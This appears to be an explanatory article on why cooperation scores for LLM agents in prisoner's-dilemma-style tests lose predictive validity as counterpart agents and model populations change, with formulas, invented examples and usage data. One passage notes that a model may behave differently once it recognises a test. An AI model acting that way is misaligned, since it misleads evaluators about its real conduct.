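# How a cooperation score for an AI agent loses predictive validity as the agents it meets change

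## What a cooperation score predicts and how its validity can decay

AI agents are programs, now mostly running on large language models, that act on their own to carry out tasks for a person or a firm. Many of these tasks bring an agent into contact with other agents, with which it may have to bargain or share a budget, and researchers have started to measure how cooperatively it behaves there. They have the agent play a set of test games and report how often it cooperates as a cooperation score. People who deploy agents want the score to predict how an agent will behave later, among other agents that the testers did not pick. Because those other agents change over time, a score that predicted well when last checked may predict badly a year later, even though the agent that earned it has not changed.

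### The prisoner's dilemma and the score

Most of the test games are social dilemmas, in which each participant gains by acting selfishly but all of them lose if everyone does. The best known is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for language models in social dilemmas, gives each player 2 points when both cooperate and 1 point when both defect. When only one defects, the defector gets 3 points and the cooperator gets none. Whatever the other player does, cooperating instead of defecting lowers a player's own score by 1 point and raises the other's by 2. A player who wants only points and plays only once therefore has no reason to cooperate, and two such players get 1 point each when they could have had 2. Repeating the game can give them a reason to cooperate,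 because each player can then respond to a defection in the next round.

The *focal agent* is the agent under test, and a *counterpart* is any agent it interacts with, in a test or in deployment. The simplest score is the share of the focal agent's decisions that were cooperative. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) tracks this rate round by round. It also tracks a narrower measure called one-shot cooperation, which is the probability that an agent cooperates at its first meeting with a counterpart it knows nothing about and will not meet again.

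Both numbers average over counterparts, which can hide differences in how an agent treats them. *SODE* (2026) measures some of these differences. It compares an agent's cooperation with generous partners, which accept a smaller share of the gains, to its cooperation with extortionate partners, which ensure that they get a larger share. It also measures how far an agent's cooperation drops after a partner betrays it. Extending this comparison to every type of counterpart in every setting gives a *response profile*, a table of how often the focal agent cooperates in each case. The cooperation score is an average of the table's entries, whose weights the test's designer chooses.

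### Level and ranking

Predictive validity is how well a score obtained now predicts behaviour observed later, so the same score can have high validity for one deployment and none for another. It has two components, level and ranking, which can fail separately. Read as a forecast of level, a score of 0.80 means that the agent will cooperate in 80% of its decisions. If it cooperates in 58%, the level error is 22 percentage points, which statisticians call miscalibration. Ranking validity is how well the scores predict which agents will cooperate more than others, and researchers usually express it as a correlation across agents. A buyer choosing between two agents needs the ranking, but an operator who has to budget for failed deals needs the level.

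Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, define predictive validity as the correlation between the order of agents inside a test and their order outside it. Their main example shows why the level of the scores matters too. In a competition on industrial maintenance tasks, 149 teams entered agents, and there was a public leaderboard and a hidden evaluation. On the planning track, the two rankings agreed fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.69 across 20 teams, but the average hidden score was 11.3 points below the public one. The leaderboard was therefore a reasonable guide for choosing a team, but its scores were too high to use as forecasts of hidden performance. On the execution track, the rank correlation was −0.13 across 13 teams, with an uncertainty interval from about −0.64 to 0.45, which is compatible with almost anything except strong agreement.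 The example illustrates errors in ranking and in level, but it isn't evidence about cooperation or the passage of time, because the scores measured skill and both evaluations belonged to one competition.

In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) come closest to testing the predictive validity of cooperation scores. They had 41 openly available models play six games, then put the same models in teams that analysed data and wrote scientific reports on a shared budget. Behaviour in the games still predicted the teams' results with model size and general ability held constant, though unevenly. In one game, every player's payoff depends on the lowest effort any player makes. Models that put more effort into this game later wrote slightly more accurate reports (0.019 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, per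 standard deviation of effort) but less complete ones (0.096 lower). Models that took more from a common pool in another game did worse on accuracy, quality and completeness.

This evidence is weaker than the 17,388 simulated runs suggest. Each model has only one set of game scores, so the regression uses just 41 models to estimate the effects of eleven predictors that vary only between models. It also has no term for other differences between models, so the reported intervals are probably too narrow. Kumar and colleagues claim only a predictive association. They did not vary the counterparts or let time pass, and validity decay depends on both.

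### Where the score and later behaviour part ways

Let $r_i(j,c)$ be the entry in agent $i$'s response profile for counterparts of type $j$ in setting $c$, where the setting covers the rules, the payoffs and what the players know about each other. The score is then

$$S_i = \sum_j p_0(j)\, r_i(j,c_0)$$

with $p_0(j)$ for the share of test interactions that involve type $j$, and $c_0$ for the setting of the test. Behaviour in deployment at time $t$ has the same form with later values:

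$$B_i(t) = \sum_j p_t(j)\, r_i(j,c_t)$$

The shares count interactions, not agents, so counterparts that the focal agent meets more often weigh more. In a repeated game, an agent's treatment of a counterpart depends on how the match has gone so far, and $r_i$ simplifies this by averaging over it. The formula also leaves out any influence that one counterpart has on how the focal agent treats the next.

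Subtracting the score from later behaviour gives

$$B_i(t) - S_i = \sum_j [p_t(j)-p_0(j)]\, r_i(j,c_0) + \sum_j p_t(j)\,[r_i(j,c_t)-r_i(j,c_0)]$$

The first sum is the effect of a new mix of counterparts, and the second is the effect of a new setting. The function $r_i$ is the same throughout because the focal agent is the same.

Four kinds of change can increase the difference. First, the mix of known counterparts may shift, so that the focal agent meets more of one type and fewer of another, though the test included both. Second, counterparts may arrive that the test did not include. For them, $p_0(j)$ is zero and nobody has measured $r_i(j,c_0)$, so reweighting the old results cannot update the score. Third, the setting may change, for instance when a platform rewrites its rules. Fourth, publishing the score may itself change the population if operators choose agents by their scores or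 counterparts learn to seek out high scorers. The literature on prediction calls this *performative shift*. It adds no further term to the formula because it works through the mix or the setting.

Two invented agents show what a shift in the mix can do. Reciprocators return cooperation; exploiters take what they can get.

| | Share in test | Share a year later | Agent A cooperates | Agent B cooperates |
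|---|---|---|---|---|
| With reciprocators | 80% | 50% | 95% | 75% |
| With exploiters | 20% | 50% | 20% | 65% |
| Overall, in the test (the score) | | | 80% | 73% |
| Overall, a year later | | | 57.5% | 70% |

Agent A's level error is 22.5 points and agent B's is 3. Their ranking has also reversed, although neither agent has changed how it treats any other agent. The reversal happens once reciprocators make up less than about 69% of interactions.

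*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares play with a fixed partner to play with shuffled partners. Human cooperation fell from 56.1% to 28.5% when partners changed, while that of the language model Phi rose from 28.0% to 50.0%. Most of the other models either cooperated more with shuffled partners or cooperated at high rates in both conditions. Tewolde and colleagues found the opposite tendency in the six models they chose. On a scale where 0 is the payoff from universal defection and 1 is the payoff from universal cooperation, the models averaged 0.59 when they played repeatedly with the same co-player and 0.32 with rotating co-players whose past moves they could see. Both studies suggest that the pairing rule matters, but they use different rules and measures (decisions in the first, payoffs in the second), and neither is enough to conclude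 that changing partners has a fixed effect on language models.

### One event, two names

Statisticians call such changes dataset shift, which occurs when the joint distribution of inputs $X$ and outcomes $Y$ differs between the data a prediction is based on and the data it is applied to. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (Souza, dos Reis and colleagues, 2020) adopts a 2012 classification based on which part of the distribution changes. In *covariate shift*, $P(X)$ changes but $P(Y \mid X)$ does not. In *concept shift*, $P(Y \mid X)$ changes, so the same input no longer predicts the same outcomes. Applied to cooperation, covariate shift means that an agent meets a new mix of counterpart types but responds to each type as before, and concept shift means that it responds differently to the same type.

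The terminology is somewhat inconsistent. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, use "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution, including one that leaves $P(Y \mid X)$ unchanged. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, give "prior probability shift" as another name for a change in $P(Y \mid X)$, whereas Souza and colleagues reserve it for a change in how common the outcomes are. Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022), in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation*, compare the competing terms in a table. Webb and colleagues usefully call a shift "pure" when only the inputs or only the relation has changed, and they allow that both can change in a single episode.

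Whether the same event is called covariate shift or concept shift can also depend on what the operator records. One operator of agent A logs the type of every counterpart. After a year, A still cooperates 95% of the time with reciprocators and 20% of the time with exploiters, but the mix of the two has changed. This is pure covariate shift. Another operator, describing the same agent over the same year, keeps only scores. Agents that scored 0.80 used to cooperate 80% of the time and now cooperate 57.5% of the time. This is pure concept shift, because the relation between score and behaviour has changed while the distribution of scores has not.

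If an operator has only the scores, counterpart type is what this literature calls *hidden context*, meaning information that is relevant to the outcome but missing from the recorded inputs. Bayram and colleagues give the example of a system that predicts the Earth's temperature from place and date alone. Its predictions go wrong as the climate warms because nothing in its data represents the warming. The setting can also be hidden. A new payment rule looks like concept shift if the log contains only counterpart types, but like covariate shift if the log also contains the rule. If the focal agent has not changed, an operator could in principle keep adding variables to the log until every shift appeared as a change in the inputs.

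The choice of name affects how an operator can correct the forecast. An operator who can see covariate shift among known types can correct it by weighting the old response profile by each type's new share. If the operator sees only that scores no longer match behaviour, they have nothing to reweight and must observe the agents again. Better records do not help with entirely new counterparts, because the log will show their arrival but the response profile will have no entry for them.

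### Other ways for a score to fail

Validity decay is a fall in predictive validity as time passes after validation, while the focal agent stays the same. Personnel psychologists have long debated whether it affects tests of job applicants. An operator who notices only that the forecasts are poor could mistake several other failures for validity decay.

A score may be unreliable, meaning that repeating the test the same afternoon would give a different number. Kumar and colleagues allow for this by treating each model's average in a game as a noisy reading of an underlying disposition and estimating the noise from the spread across simulations. Around 20 simulations per model gave them dependable readings. This noise weakens the score's correlation with later behaviour from the start, but it does not grow as the score ages, and running more test games reduces it.

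A cooperation score may never have predicted behaviour in deployment. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* gives several reasons why cooperation in toy games is a poor guide to real conduct. The games are much simpler than deployment, and current models react to details of wording that are unrelated to the structure of the game. Classic dilemmas also very likely occur in the training data. A model may cooperate because it is bad at pursuing its own goal, in which case better models will cooperate less, and it may behave differently once it recognises a test. A score to which these objections apply was never valid, so a single poor result cannot show that validity has decayed. Showing decay also requires an earlier check in which the same scores matched behaviour in deployment.

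An update to the focal agent differs from these changes because it replaces $r_i$ itself. In one-shot games, Tewolde and colleagues found that the older model GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the dilemmas, while GPT-5.2, from the same company, almost always defected. If a firm moved its product from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 without renaming it, the old score would describe an agent that the firm no longer runs. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) likewise finds, in 38 games, that cooperative behaviour differs between providers and between generations of models. The new version therefore needs its own score. Other firms also update their agents, which are among the counterparts that the focal agent meets, so a single release can make one operator's score obsolete immediately and gradually reduce the validity of other operators'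 scores.

### Acts and outcomes

$B_i(t)$ describes what the focal agent does. Operators often care more about outcomes, such as whether a deal closes or a shared budget lasts, and these also depend on what the other agents do. With the payoffs given above, an agent that always cooperates earns 2 points a round among cooperators and nothing among defectors. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, the model Qwen cooperated in every round, with both fixed and shuffled partners. A forecast that it would always cooperate would have been correct in both conditions but would not have predicted its earnings.

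A forecast for a group can also be roughly right while the forecasts for its members are wrong. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) placed copies of a language model on a network of 625 positions, where each played a prisoner's dilemma with its neighbours, and compared the results with an earlier experiment on people. The model reproduced the early fall in cooperation and the later plateau, with an average rate of 0.29 against 0.37 for the human players. But individual agents' cooperation rates varied much less than people's (a standard deviation of 0.07 against 0.17), and the agents reacted differently to what their neighbours had just done. The agreement at the group level also partly reflects selection, since the researchers tried nine models and kept the one whose total came closest.

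The Cooperative AI Foundation recommends studying which properties an agent has separately from how those properties affect outcomes. The results of Kumar and colleagues concern outcomes, for teams made up of a single model. They lend some support to the idea that game scores are informative outside the games, but they do not show whether the scores predict how one agent treats a varied and changing set of counterparts.

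### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting validity decay rests on four claims.

- P1: agents cooperate differently with different counterparts.
- P2: the counterpart population changes.
- P3: it changes in respects to which agents respond.
- P4: agents respond differently from one another.

If P1 to P3 hold, the level that a score predicts can become wrong, and if P4 also holds, so can the ranking. How large the errors are and how soon they appear depend on the size of the effects, which the premises do not specify.

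P1 would fail for agents with flat response profiles, and some agents have them. Qwen always cooperated, and in the one-shot games run by Tewolde and colleagues, the recent models nearly always defected, regardless of their co-player. Changing the mix of co-players would not affect such scores, although when all the agents score zero, the scores cannot rank them. The profiles stop being flat once agents have information about each other. When co-players rotated and could see each other's record, the same models defected 80% to 100% of the time against a co-player that had defected in the previous round. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gave models a graded signal of how similar their counterpart was to them and found that such signals can induce cooperation, with drastic differences between models. P1 therefore applies to settings in which agents know something about each other, which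 would presumably include most commerce between agents.

P2 fails in a closed system, such as one where a single firm runs a fixed set of agents and freezes their versions. It is easy to believe on open platforms, where providers release new models and users switch to them. But the population is counted in interactions, so new agents that have none don't change it.

People tend to take P3 for granted. A population could turn over completely without affecting a score, provided that the focal agent treats the newcomers as it treated their predecessors. In a small example from *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, the choice of dataset used to compute the similarity signal had little or no effect on cooperation, so the focal agent would have behaved much the same towards counterparts whose signals came from a different dataset. Bayram and colleagues make the general point that a change in the inputs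 need not harm a predictor, so detectors that monitor only the inputs may raise false alarms. Changes can also cancel out, as when a platform gains exploiters and at the same time adopts a rule that makes agents more forgiving.

If P4 were false, all agents would shift together, so every forecast of level would be off by a similar amount and the ranking would survive, much as it did on the planning track of the maintenance competition. The ranking can also hold when P4 is true. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Phi's cooperation rose by 22 points when partners were shuffled instead of fixed, while Gemma's fell by 5, from 93% to 88%, which still left Gemma 38 points ahead. Two agents change places only when their responses differ by more than the gap between their scores, so the ranking is least secure among agents with similar scores.

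## Who an agent's counterparts are and how fast they change

Whether the counterpart population changes, as claimed in P2, depends partly on what counts as a different counterpart. If an operator moves an agent to a new language model, the agent has changed in one respect, but it may still act for the same firm under the same instructions.

### The components of a counterpart

Every counterpart runs on some version of a base model, the language model that produces its decisions. Its operator adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before all other input, which can make one copy of a model a generous partner and another a hard bargainer. The counterpart's tools determine what it can do, such as look up another agent's record, and its memory determines whether it can respond to a betrayal from last week. Its behavior also depends on the person or firm it acts for, since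 otherwise identical agents have opposing goals in a deal if one represents the buyer and the other the seller.

Counterparts that run the same base model may behave differently if different companies host it. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that any company can host them. Hosts of the same model may compress it differently, add different safety filters or let it read different amounts of text at once. Li and colleagues therefore treat each combination of model version, host and time as a separate service. In a long repeated game, a host with a low text limit could cut off the early rounds, removing a defection that the same model would still have in its input on another host.

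Some counterparts may not have a fixed model. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) describes a hosting platform whose users can build routers, programs that choose a model for each request. An agent that uses a router could start a negotiation on one model and finish it on another.

With this many components, nearly every counterpart is unique, so a response profile has to group counterparts into broader types. A tester can group them by behaviour, as with the reciprocators and exploiters above, or by base model. Most turnover data use the base model because that is what hosting companies log.

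### Who meets whom

The forecast should weight each type of counterpart by its share of the focal agent's interactions, which can differ widely from its share of the agents on the platform. Suppose there are 100 other agents and 5 of them are exploiters. If each exploiter approaches the focal agent ten times as often as each of the others does, exploiters are 5% of the agents but account for 34% of the interactions.

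Exploiters have a reason to be this persistent only with some agents. In the earlier example, agent A cooperated with exploiters 20% of the time and agent B 65% of the time, so exploiters that can choose will go to B. Two focal agents on the same platform then meet different populations, and the share $p_t(j)$ strictly needs a second index for the focal agent. This can change the forecast ranking. B overtook A when both met equal numbers of reciprocators and exploiters. But if exploiters make up 80% of the agents B meets and still only 20% of those A meets, B cooperates in 67% of its decisions and A in 80%, so A ranks above B, as it did in the test.

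Agents also choose which other agents to call. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) describes how they do this under Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google released in April 2025 to let agents from different firms work together. A provider publishes an agent card, a file that describes its agent's skills in the provider's own words. A client agent receives a task and some addresses, reads the cards at those addresses and decides which agent to call, without a person reviewing the choice. The protocol doesn't specify where the addresses come from. They may come from a curated registry or the client's own configuration, and either would limit the choice before the client reads a card. A provider can therefore change which clients call its agent by rewriting the description on its card, even when no agent has joined or left.

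### Two measures of a changing population

The *total variation distance* between two populations is the share of one that would have to be replaced to turn it into the other. It is half the sum of the absolute changes in share:

$$TV = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j |p_t(j)-p_0(j)|$$

The formula halves the sum because each replaced interaction appears in it twice, as a loss for one type and a gain for another. A distance of 0 means that the shares are identical, and 1 means that the populations have no type in common. In this invented example, the users of one model gradually move to its new version:

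| Counterpart's base model | Share at validation | Share a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Model X, version 1 | 60% | 10% |
| Model X, version 2 | 0% | 50% |
| Model Y | 40% | 40% |

The changes are 50, 50 and 0 points, so the distance is 0.50. But if the tester counts both versions as model X, the distance is 0. Merging types can lower the distance but never raise it. A turnover figure therefore means little without the types used to calculate it.

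The *effective number of types* measures how varied a single population is. It is the exponential of the entropy:

$$N = \exp\Big(-\sum_j p(j)\ln p(j)\Big)$$

$N$ equals the number of types when all are equally common, and it falls towards 1 as one type takes over. In the table, it rises from 1.96 to 2.57 over a year. The later value is below 3, the number of types present by then, because one of them is rare. $N$ gives a rough idea of how many types a test has to include, but it can stay the same even when every type is replaced. If two new models took over the 60% and 40% shares, $N$ would still be 1.96, while the total variation distance from the old population would be 1.

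### Turnover in the models people use

Nixon and colleagues released their hosting platform's log for the year from 11 April 2025. It records 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users to 9,174 models. In the early months, models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, such as DeepSeek-V3-0324 and DeepSeek-R1, received most of the traffic. Their shares then declined, while newer models such as Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3.2 became prominent. A growing part of the traffic went to models outside the leading group. The number of models in use on a given day rose from fewer than 100 to a peak of more than 400, then settled somewhat lower. Private models, which individual users had deployed for restricted access, made up more than half of the total and accounted for much of the fluctuation. A tester would have had no access to most of them. Anyone can use the public log to compute the total variation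 distance between two months of traffic.

Traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to several hundred models, changed in a similar way. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) covers over 100 trillion tokens (word fragments) of this traffic, mainly from November 2024 to November 2025. Two DeepSeek models at first accounted for more than half of the traffic to open-weight models. By late 2025, no model had more than 25% of that traffic, and five to seven models shared most of it. Over the same period, Chinese open-weight models' weekly share of all traffic rose from as little as 1.2% to nearly 30% in some weeks. The total variation distance between two weeks is at least as large as the change in any group's share, so the distance between the most different weeks was at least about 0.28.

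Aubakirova and colleagues also tracked users by the month in which they started using a model. The groups with the highest retention started with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 or Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, and about 40% of these users were still active on the model in the fifth month. Users who started later left faster. For some models, such as Llama 4 Maverick, no month's group of new users stayed. Some users of DeepSeek's models left and came back, so a population can also move back towards an earlier mix of models.

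These users probably switch more readily than most, because OpenRouter, which wrote the study with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, sells access to many models through a single connection. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, used a longer run of OpenRouter's data, from January 2024 to April 2026, and found that the average account used more than five models and 70% of accounts used at least two providers. They estimate that OpenRouter handles about 2% of the world's token consumption and expect its data to overrepresent developers and sophisticated users.

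The fastest turnover on record is among machines that people run themselves. Ollama is a program that runs open-weight models on a person's own computer or rented server, and some owners leave it open to the internet. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned for such servers every day from 14 February 2025 to 13 February 2026 and obtained data on 362 days. They found 152,137 addresses, but only about 13,250 on an average day. Roughly 770 addresses, or 5.8% of the daily population, appeared each day, and as many disappeared. The median address was visible on 5 days, and 26.4% of addresses were visible on only one.

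Only 10.3% of the addresses were visible on 90 days or more, but the published counts imply that these supplied at least two fifths of all daily sightings. A client that called a random exposed server on a random day would therefore reach a long-lived one far more often than the median of 5 days suggests. New servers also resembled the ones they replaced, with similar models and versions of Ollama. The median model name stayed visible somewhere in the population for 18 days, and the median version of Ollama for 114. Individual servers thus came and went much faster than types of server did, and only the types enter the formula for behaviour in deployment. Some of the measured churn may be servers changing their addresses.

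### Releases and retirements

New models give operators a reason to switch. Epoch AI, a research institute, keeps a capabilities index that combines results from many benchmarks. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and that the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, The Decoder's news report on the same analysis, says the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. Individual product lines can release new models about as often. *OpenAI API models*, a list that volunteers maintain on endoflife.date, dates GPT-6.1 Sol to 29 September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Sol to 17 November, also seven weeks apart. Most users do not switch every seven weeks, though, so the counterpart population must change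 more slowly than the top of the index.

Model retirements limit how long they can wait. The table pairs the date in each model's version name with the date its standard access ends, according to OpenAI and Anthropic's *Model deprecations*.

| Model | Version dated | Access ends | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | January 2026 | 22 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | April 2026 | 25 |
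| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | June 2026 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 |
| GPT-4o (older remaining version) | August 2024 | January 2027 | 29 |
| o3 | April 2025 | December 2026 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | April 2027 | 17 |

At both companies, the newer models in the table are available for less time than the older ones. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. OpenAI promises six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants, while previews may get as little as two weeks. However, it announced GPT-4o's retirement only three months ahead.

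Voluntary switching is spread over months, but a retirement forces a model's remaining users to move by a set date. The move can also skip several generations. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna to users of GPT-4o, and GPT-6.1 Sol to users of o3 and GPT-5. Tewolde and colleagues found a large difference in cooperation between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, so such a jump could change the behavior of many counterparts at once. Not every user faces the same deadline, however. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity after a shutdown, and Amazon's and Google's cloud services set their own retirement dates for Anthropic's models. People who have already downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it.

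### Reasons to expect slower change

Demand at any given moment is concentrated in a few models. In the last quarter of 2025, Li and colleagues sampled requests that passed through AI Ping, a service that measures and routes traffic to hosts of open-weight models. Among the 16 model families they display, the largest received 32.0% of the requests and the top five received 87.4%. The effective number of types was 6.55, which overstates the variety among developers because the two largest entries, with 57.3% of the requests between them, are both DeepSeek models. A test with six or seven well-chosen base models could therefore have covered most of this traffic, if the counterparts' other components mattered little.

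Old versions also stay in use. DeepSeek-V3 and R1, which the study counts together, still led the sample after DeepSeek released V3.1 and V3.2, and Qwen2.5-72B kept a visible share after later Qwen releases. Li and colleagues suggest that a team that has tuned its prompts and run its tests on one version has little reason to switch. They add that a snapshot of one quarter cannot show how fast users migrate. Nixon and colleagues also found that most users send few requests and use few models, while a few heavy users spread their requests over many.

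Few operators of the exposed Ollama servers updated them. For five security flaws, Xu and colleagues tracked the addresses running a version older than the fix. By the end of the period, between 0.43% and 2.90% of them had upgraded in place, while 30% to 65% had disappeared. The most common version over the whole year dated from 2024. The share of servers running old versions still fell for most of the flaws, but mainly because new servers arrived with later versions. An operator may therefore see a counterpart population move to newer versions even though few of its members have updated.

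A few models can hold most of the traffic in every month and still be different models by the end of the year, so concentration is consistent with the evidence of turnover. But it can make the change more sudden. If all users of a model with a 32% share moved to its successor, the total variation distance by version would rise by 0.32 in one step. Among a hundred equally common models, the same event would add 0.01. A concentrated population may stay close to the one in the test for months, then differ from it sharply when a leading model is replaced.

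### Model traffic and encounters between agents

All of these figures describe requests to models, and most requests do not involve a second agent. Aubakirova and colleagues report that more than half of open-weight use was roleplay and storytelling. Borri and colleagues count requests in which the model calls an external tool, which is a closer measure of agent activity. The share of tokens in such requests rose from near zero in 2024 to about half by April 2026. But a tool call may be a web search or a database query, and the count does not distinguish these from a call to another firm's agent. Tokens are also the wrong unit for counting an agent's counterparts, because a program that reads a long document uses far more tokens than one that answers an offer with a single word.

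The 2026 studies that look for agents directly count the agents available to meet, not the meetings themselves. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million internet domains for agent cards and found 310 valid ones. The probe misses agents inside company networks, but it suggests that few firms had opened an agent to strangers through the protocol that uses these cards. Agents can also be counted through ERC-8004, a standard launched on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026, under which agents register an identity and collect feedback from those they deal with. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) documents the first 10,000 to register. Many registrations may have no working agent behind them. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined three blockchains and found that only 3% to 15% of registrations, depending on the chain, had a valid file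 with at least one service address. Counting registrations would therefore overstate the number of reachable agents more than sixfold. The study also collected feedback and payment records, which are better evidence of encounters because each involves two parties, though feedback covers only the dealings that somebody chose to rate.

For P2, the good evidence covers only base models, over one time scale. The base models in use changed substantially within a year on two platforms where users can switch easily, and model retirements will force similar changes on less mobile users within one to two and a half years. System prompts, tools, memory and the interests that agents serve may change faster or slower, and the usage data contain almost nothing about them.

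An operator could log its own agent's encounters to learn who the counterparts are and how fast they change, but counterparts do not have to reveal what they are. Agent2Agent defines 14 fields for an agent card, including a name, a description, a version number and a list of skills, but none for the base model or the system prompt. If a provider replaces the model without updating the card, the log will still show the same counterpart.

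## When the mix of known counterparts shifts

In the simplest kind of validity decay, only the shares of known counterpart types change. The error is then the first sum in the formula above, which an operator can calculate from the agent's response profile and the new shares.

### A reversed ranking

In this invented example, agents X, Y and Z meet only cooperative partners and exploiters. The first two rows show their response profiles. The remaining rows show their overall cooperation rates as cooperative partners become less common, and how those rates correlate with the original scores.

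| | X | Y | Z | Correlation with scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With cooperative partners | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.80 | |
| With exploiters | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 | |
| 90% cooperative partners (the score) | 0.70 | 0.865 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| 80% cooperative partners | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| 75% cooperative partners | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 70% cooperative partners | 0.70 | 0.695 | 0.74 | −0.12 |
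| 40% cooperative partners | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.68 | −0.91 |

Y has the highest score and X the lowest. By the time cooperative partners make up 40% of interactions, the order has reversed, so a buyer who chose Y for its score has the least cooperative of the three agents.

Y's level error grows by 0.85 points for every point of share that exploiters gain, while the ranking changes in steps. Z overtakes Y when the share of cooperative partners falls below 77%, X overtakes Y below 71%, and X overtakes Z below 50%. An operator would have found a nearly perfect correlation at 80% and none at 70%. With more agents, the decline would usually be smoother, because different pairs change places at different points.

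### Limits on the change

The total variation distance limits how far a shift in the mix can move an agent's cooperation rate. If the distance is $TV$, the types that gained share gained $TV$ in total, and the other types lost the same amount. The rate falls furthest if every lost interaction was with the type that the agent cooperates with most and every gained interaction is with the type it cooperates with least. The opposite replacement gives the largest rise. So

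$$\Big|\sum_j [p_t(j)-p_0(j)]\, r_i(j,c_0)\Big| \le TV \times \big(\max_j r_i(j,c_0) - \min_j r_i(j,c_0)\big)$$

The term in brackets on the right is the range of the agent's response profile. For Y it is 0.85, and the move from 90% to 40% cooperative partners is a distance of 0.5, so the limit is 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425. Y's rate fell by exactly this amount, because the limit is always exact when there are only two types. With more types, the true change is usually smaller than the limit because gains and losses partly cancel.

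An operator can also use the limit to calculate how far the mix can shift before the level error becomes unacceptable. If an error of 5 points is acceptable, Y's score is usable until about 6% of Y's interactions have changed type, and Z's until 25% have. X's score is usable under any mix of the two types.

A similar limit applies to the ranking. When the mix shifts, the gap between two agents' overall cooperation rates can change by at most $TV$ times the range of their gaps with each type. Y is 15 points ahead of Z with cooperative partners and 50 points behind with exploiters, so the range is 65 points. Y's score is 8.5 points higher than Z's, so the two cannot change places until $TV$ reaches 8.5/65, or about 0.13. An agent that cooperates more than another with every type will rank higher under any mix of those types.

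The shifts in model traffic described earlier give a rough idea of how much an agent's overall cooperation rate could change. On OpenRouter, the weekly share of Chinese open-weight models varied by up to about 28 points within a year. If an agent treated those models as one type and all others as another, and its cooperation rates with the two types differed by 20 points, that shift would have changed its overall rate by less than 6 points. For an agent with Y's range, the same shift would have changed it by about 24 points.

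### Measured response profiles

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) published response profiles for four recent models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each model wrote 25 complete strategies in plain language for each of three attitudes (aggressive, cooperative and neutral), then converted them into programs that chose the moves. Each model's 75 programs played each other in matches of 1,000 rounds. The table shows how often the cooperative strategies cooperated with strategies of each attitude. The last two columns give weighted averages of these rates for two populations of partners, one split equally among the three attitudes and one that is two-thirds aggressive, one-sixth cooperative and one-sixth neutral.

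| Cooperative strategies written by | With aggressive | With cooperative | With neutral | Equal thirds | Two-thirds aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.630 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.298 | 0.991 | 0.992 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.088 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.026 | 1.000 | 0.940 | 0.66 | 0.34 |

The distance between the two populations is one third. GPT-5.4 Mini's rate falls by 31 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 12, both close to the limits that their ranges imply. The order of the four models does not change, and the correlation between the last two columns is above 0.99. All four cooperate almost fully with cooperative and neutral partners, so their order depends on how they treat aggressive ones, and a larger share of aggressive partners widens the gaps between them. A score from the first population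 would have predicted the models' ranking in the second well, but their cooperation rates poorly.

However, each model's strategies played only against strategies by the same model. Gemini 3.1 Pro's aggressive strategies were mild, cooperating 41% of the time with each other and 63% with the cooperative ones, while GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies cooperated in under 3% of rounds with any partner. When cooperative and aggressive strategies met, their cooperation rates were within 0.001 of each other for every model. This would happen if the cooperative strategies mostly copied their opponent's last move, in which case the first column describes the opponents as much as the focal agents. The table is better evidence that the mix of counterparts affects each model's cooperation rate than that Gemini 3.1 Pro is the most cooperative of the four.

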